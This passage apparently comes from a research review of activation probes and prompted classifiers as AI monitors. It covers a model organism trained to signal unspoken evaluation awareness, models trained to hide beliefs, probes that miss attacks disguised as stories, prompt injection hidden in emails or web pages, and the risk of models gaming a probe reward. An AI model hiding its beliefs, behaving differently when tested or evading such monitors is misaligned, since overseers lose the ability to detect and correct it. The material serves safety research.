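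In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues cite these figures and describe a model they built to test whether probes could fill the gap. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most remarks about tests from the model's reasoning. The sign served as a label for whether the model believed a conversation was a test. It appeared in 2.6% of replies to one set of harmful requests, but in 93.9% when the system prompt described the conversation as an evaluation.

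The researchers fitted ten linear probes to the original model, so none had learned what the sign meant. They applied the probes to activations from before the sign appeared. The table shows AUCs just before the model began to reason. The contrastive direction comes from prompts that describe either an evaluation or ordinary use.

| Test data | Best trained probe | A contrastive direction |
|---|---|---|
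| WildChat, real conversations | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

All four contrastive directions had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance. Even the median of 0.661 overstates performance, because Donnelly and colleagues chose the best of ten probes and several token positions using the same labels they scored them on. The high scores on BBH are also very weak evidence, because prompts there began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

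The contrastive direction was a poor probe, but steering along it changed the model's behaviour. On another set of harmful requests, it raised the share of replies with the sign from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the opposite way lowered the share to 0.2%. Sadeghi and Becker likewise found that a direction for truthfulness can steer a model well and still be a poor probe.

Some of the probes' errors may be due to the labels. The sign appeared mostly on prompts that look like exam questions and rarely on harmful requests, even though the original model sometimes remarked that those requests might be tests. A probe that correctly detected this suspicion would be marked wrong whenever the sign was missing. The study is still strong evidence against relying on these probes, because they failed on a model that responds to fairly obvious cues.

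### Does a constructed lie resemble a real one?

The main doubt about all these experiments is whether a model trained or instructed to lie resembles one that misreports on its own. A model trained to call the sky green might come to believe it, or might learn to repeat the sentence without any belief about it. In either case, a probe would have no contradicting belief to find. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models built by other researchers and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If a probe fails on such a model, the reason may be that the model wasn't lying.

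Cooney and colleagues tried to fix this by training 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French but, when asked, says it doesn't know the user's gender. The translations are much better evidence of a belief than a memorized denial would be.

Detectors that use activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy between 0.50 and 0.65 on these models, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on the same base models when instructed to lie. A detector's accuracy on prompted lies is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on trained ones, even in the same model family. The comparison with text readers is less fair, because a judge can read the belief directly in the reasoning that the researchers used to verify it. This problem is hard to avoid because showing that a model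 secretly believes something already requires some form of lie detection.

Eliciting lies through pressure avoids training the model to lie, but it doesn't establish what the model believes. Hopkins and colleagues asked questions neutrally, repeated them under pressure and looked for contradictions. About a quarter of their labels changed when a stronger model reviewed them. In some cases, a model picked a wrong answer because a star marked it, then justified the choice without mentioning the star. The model may have been lying, or it may have had no access to the reason for its choice. Role-play is also ambiguous, because a model playing a company spokesperson may represent different facts as true.

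Constructed models are still useful because researchers know which of their answers are false, which they need to know to score a detector. If a probe fails on a model with a well-verified belief and an obvious trigger, researchers have little reason to trust it on a subtler case. It is harder to generalize from a success. Mallen and colleagues made only small changes to models that already knew the answers, and even then the best method recovered less of the gap after full fine-tuning (69%) than after lighter fine-tuning (76%). Misreporting that develops over a long training run could change the representations much more. A model might also learn to evade probes, which these experiments were not designed to test.

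Mallen and colleagues also describe a case their experiments don't cover, in which a model never aims at the truth but answers differently from an honest model only on questions people can't check. A probe trained on questions people can check could end up like the human simulator Christiano and colleagues described, and agree with the model's false answers.

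## Probes and prompted classifiers in practical use

Someone who wants to flag dangerous requests or filter out wrong answers needs an accurate, affordable classifier, not a theory of what the model represents. A prompt is much easier to set up than a probe, and Josh Engels, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks they should usually prompt a language model. He thinks a probe may be better when the model is already running on the text and cost matters, when the model's output can't be trusted, when the criterion is hard to put into a prompt, or when the model states its confidence inaccurately.

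### What a probe costs

A linear probe reuses activations that the monitored model already computes to answer the request, so it adds only a weighted sum for each token. For an activation of 8,000 numbers, that is about 16,000 arithmetic operations. A separate classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion per token, a million times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) also reports a six-order-of-magnitude reduction in computation.

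Most of this advantage disappears if the monitored model's activations aren't available, for instance because the model is closed. The probe then needs activations from a second model run over the same text, which takes nearly as much compute as prompting that second model. The probe saves only the compute needed to process instructions, write a verdict and run any layers above the one it reads.

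Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 1,000 of them dangerous, and a prompted classifier costs a tenth of a cent per request. A lenient probe that flags 90% of the dangerous requests and 20% of the harmless ones would flag 900 + 199,800 = 200,700 requests a day.

| Arrangement | Requests a second model reads | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier on every request | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
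| Probe on the model that answers the requests | 0 | Almost nothing |
| Probe on a separate model of the classifier's size | 1,000,000 | Somewhat under $1,000 |
| Lenient probe, with flagged requests sent to the classifier | 200,700 | About $201 |

The last arrangement saves 80% of the cost, but it can never catch the 100 dangerous requests that the probe let through.

### Accuracy against prompted classifiers

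McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect conversations in which a model's response could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six outside datasets, with labels from GPT-4o throughout. Their preferred design, an attention probe, gives every token a linear score v·h and takes a weighted average, in which the weights depend on a second learned vector q:

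score = Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)(v·hⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ).

This lets a few important words count for more than the rest of the conversation, though the probe is no longer strictly linear.

The probes on Llama-3.3-70B had an average AUC above 0.91. They beat prompted models with 8 and 12 billion parameters but generally did worse than prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters and a fine-tuned model with 8 billion. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. In the service above, the probe would catch 430 of the 1,000 dangerous requests and the language model would catch 550, but each would also raise 9,990 false alarms. Only 4% to 5% of the flagged requests would be dangerous, so neither classifier should block users on its own.

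Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would be used improved them, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The language models did not get these examples, so the comparison again favours the probes, which had seen more labels. Still, retraining a probe on a few new examples is easy. The probes also made some crude errors. One flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

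Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied the harder problem of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks among ordinary programming and security questions. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They compared classifiers by a weighted average of error rates on nine test sets, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions and 5 for missed attacks. An alternative version lowered the weight for missed attacks to 1.

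| Classifier | Weighted error | Weighted error, alternative | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 1.32% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 0.94% | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 1.78% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Windowed attention probe | 2.64% | 0.88% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary attention probe | 3.53% | 0.94% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
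| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 1.63% | 99.1% | 0.5% |

(The last two columns use the thresholds chosen with the main weights.)

Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but with the main weights, Flash and Pro both have lower errors than any probe. With the alternative weights, the windowed probe has a lower error than all three language models. The ranking depends on the weight given to missed attacks, and the error bars are wide. It is more impressive that the probe comes so close at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A badly worded prompt is unlikely to explain the small gap, since none of eight other prompts reduced both kinds of error.

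The successful probes here pass each activation through a small neural network first, so they are not linear. Kramár and colleagues also used training settings designed for larger probes, which may have hurt the linear probe's performance. On other classification tasks, their linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, while an earlier study's logistic regression exceeded 0.94.

### Long inputs

The linear probe missed nearly all long attacks because it averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens, each scoring +5, in an input of 900,000 tokens whose other tokens score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

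Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this but gives a long harmless input hundreds of thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm. A linear probe that took the highest moving average missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless inputs and 75% of harmless conversations about security.

The windowed probe computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so a single odd token matters less. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short texts, and it still worked on inputs of nearly a million tokens. Training an ordinary attention probe on long inputs gave similar accuracy but required 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

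Disguised attacks remain a problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, the windowed probe missed 42% of them and prompted Flash missed 21%. On a set of known tricks for getting past safeguards, the probe missed fewer than Flash did (2.4% versus 8.7%).

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

A probe and a prompted classifier can be combined in a cascade. The probe accepts requests with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade with Flash had a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. They give the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The 3% figure is more consistent with that cost, unless the requests sent to Flash were unusually short.

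The cascade can beat Flash because the probe is sometimes right when Flash is wrong. But the error bars overlap, so the cost savings are much more certain than the accuracy gain.

McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the language model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, and averaged the two classifiers' scores. This often matched a language model's accuracy with a third to a half of the compute, and it improved on every language model except the strongest. The median suits their test sets, in which half the conversations were high-stakes. In a service where one request in a thousand is dangerous, the median request is clearly harmless, and the doubtful ones would have probe scores near the top.

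### When the output can't be trusted

Deception is the usual example of this exception, but deception probes have so far transferred poorly to new kinds of lies. The evidence is better for attacks on AI agents, in which someone hides an instruction in an email or web page that the agent will read. The agent's output can't be trusted here because the agent may already be following the hidden instruction.

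In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction. In eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.98 on new tasks, attacks and system prompts. These figures are slightly too high because the researchers picked the best layer using the same test data. Many of the agents still carried out the injected instructions.

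When the probe gave a warning, Dong and colleagues inserted a short reminder about hidden instructions at the start of the agent's reasoning. On difficult tests, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B.

Detecting the hidden instruction doesn't require knowledge that only the agent has. The instruction is in the text, and a probe on Qwen3-8B applied to other agents' transcripts did about as well as probes on those agents themselves. A separate prompted classifier could also look for it. The probe's main advantages are that it takes little compute and doesn't rely on the agent to report the attack. Probes also stayed accurate when attackers adapted, with AUCs of 0.999 and 0.992 in two models after an automated search for instructions that worked.

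### Criteria taught by examples

A good correction of a false claim identifies the error, replaces it with something specific and adds no new mistake. These criteria are hard to state precisely, but examples can show them. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label claims and corrections written by Gemma-3-12B, then trained attention probes on Gemma's activations to predict the labels.

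In one test, Gemma generated 256 responses to each of its own false claims, and a scorer picked the best. The probes picked successful responses nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's own written scores from 1 to 10 did. Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the ranking but can't express it when asked. But only the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, and written scores are a weak baseline.

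The practical benefit doesn't depend on that interpretation. Prasad and colleagues used the probes to reward Gemma during further training. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for having Gemini check every response. (The probes also needed Gemini's labels beforehand.)

The trained model made 58% fewer false claims with best-of-32 sampling and corrections inserted into its text. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the model making fewer errors unaided. Of the claims the probes flagged, 85% were false, but the probes found only 56% of all false claims.

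Training against a probe could teach a model to score well on the probe without improving its answers. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues computed the rewards from a frozen copy of the original model. Gemini's checks suggest that this worked, though it might fail with longer training.

### Predicting failure before the answer

Calibration accounted for much of the probes' advantage in the older models that Liu and colleagues tested. A related practical question is whether a model can predict from the question alone that it will answer incorrectly, so that a system can abstain or call a better model before generating an answer.

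Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this on six models. They trained a difference-of-means probe on trivia questions and compared it with the model's stated confidence and a classifier that used only a text encoder's version of the question. The AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
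| Trivia | 0.826 | 0.580 | 0.759 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.594 | 0.583 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.694 | 0.672 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.665 | 0.568 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.913 | 0.449 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 0.499 | 0.598 | 0.573 |

For the other five models, the text encoder beat the probe on trivia but did worse on cities and birth years. The probe therefore seems to detect something about the model's own knowledge that carries over to new subjects, while the encoder learns which trivia questions are hard. Training on as few as 160 questions gave fairly good results.

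These AUCs don't measure calibration. Several smaller models' stated confidence had an AUC of about 0.5, the score a model would get by giving the same number every time. The researchers did not test better ways of asking, such as P(True) with worked examples.

The probes failed on school maths partly because they transferred poorly, since probes trained on those problems predicted success on them reasonably well. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on maths and varied how long GPT-OSS-20B reasoned before answering. The model answered each problem five times, and they scored its most common answer.

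| Reasoning | Correct answers | Linear probe, AUC | Small neural network, AUC | Word frequencies, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe's performance probably declines because the probe reads the activations before the reasoning starts. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information is still there in a nonlinear form, because the neural network's AUC recovered to 0.76. But that recovery is not well supported. The AUCs are averages over three test sets, and the model with high reasoning failed only two of the 30 problems in one set, so a third of the average depends on two failures. On nearly 3,000 other competition problems, the correlation between the neural network's predictions and the model's success rate fell from 0.44 to 0.11. The linear probe's correlation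 also fell on those problems, from 0.58 to 0.40, so its decline is well supported.

### Choosing between models

Even an imperfect forecast can save money by sending easy questions to cheap models. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each model in a pool and chose the model with the highest value of

predicted chance of success − λ × cost,

where cost runs from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much it matters. Suppose a cheap model has a cost of 0.1 and an expensive one a cost of 1, with λ = 0.1. On a hard question, predicted chances of 0.60 and 0.90 give values of 0.59 and 0.80, so the expensive model answers. On an easy one, 0.93 and 0.97 give 0.92 and 0.87, and the cheap model answers.

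On MATH, a set of competition problems, the method matched the strongest model's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, a 30-problem test, it matched the strongest model's 93.3% at a reported 37% lower cost. On GSM8K, where a small maths model already did as well as the expensive one, the method used the small model.

The rule counts only the cost of generating each model's output, but every model in the pool must also process the question to produce activations for its probe. This adds little when a short maths problem leads to a long answer, but it could use up much of the saving when the input is a long document and the answer is one word.
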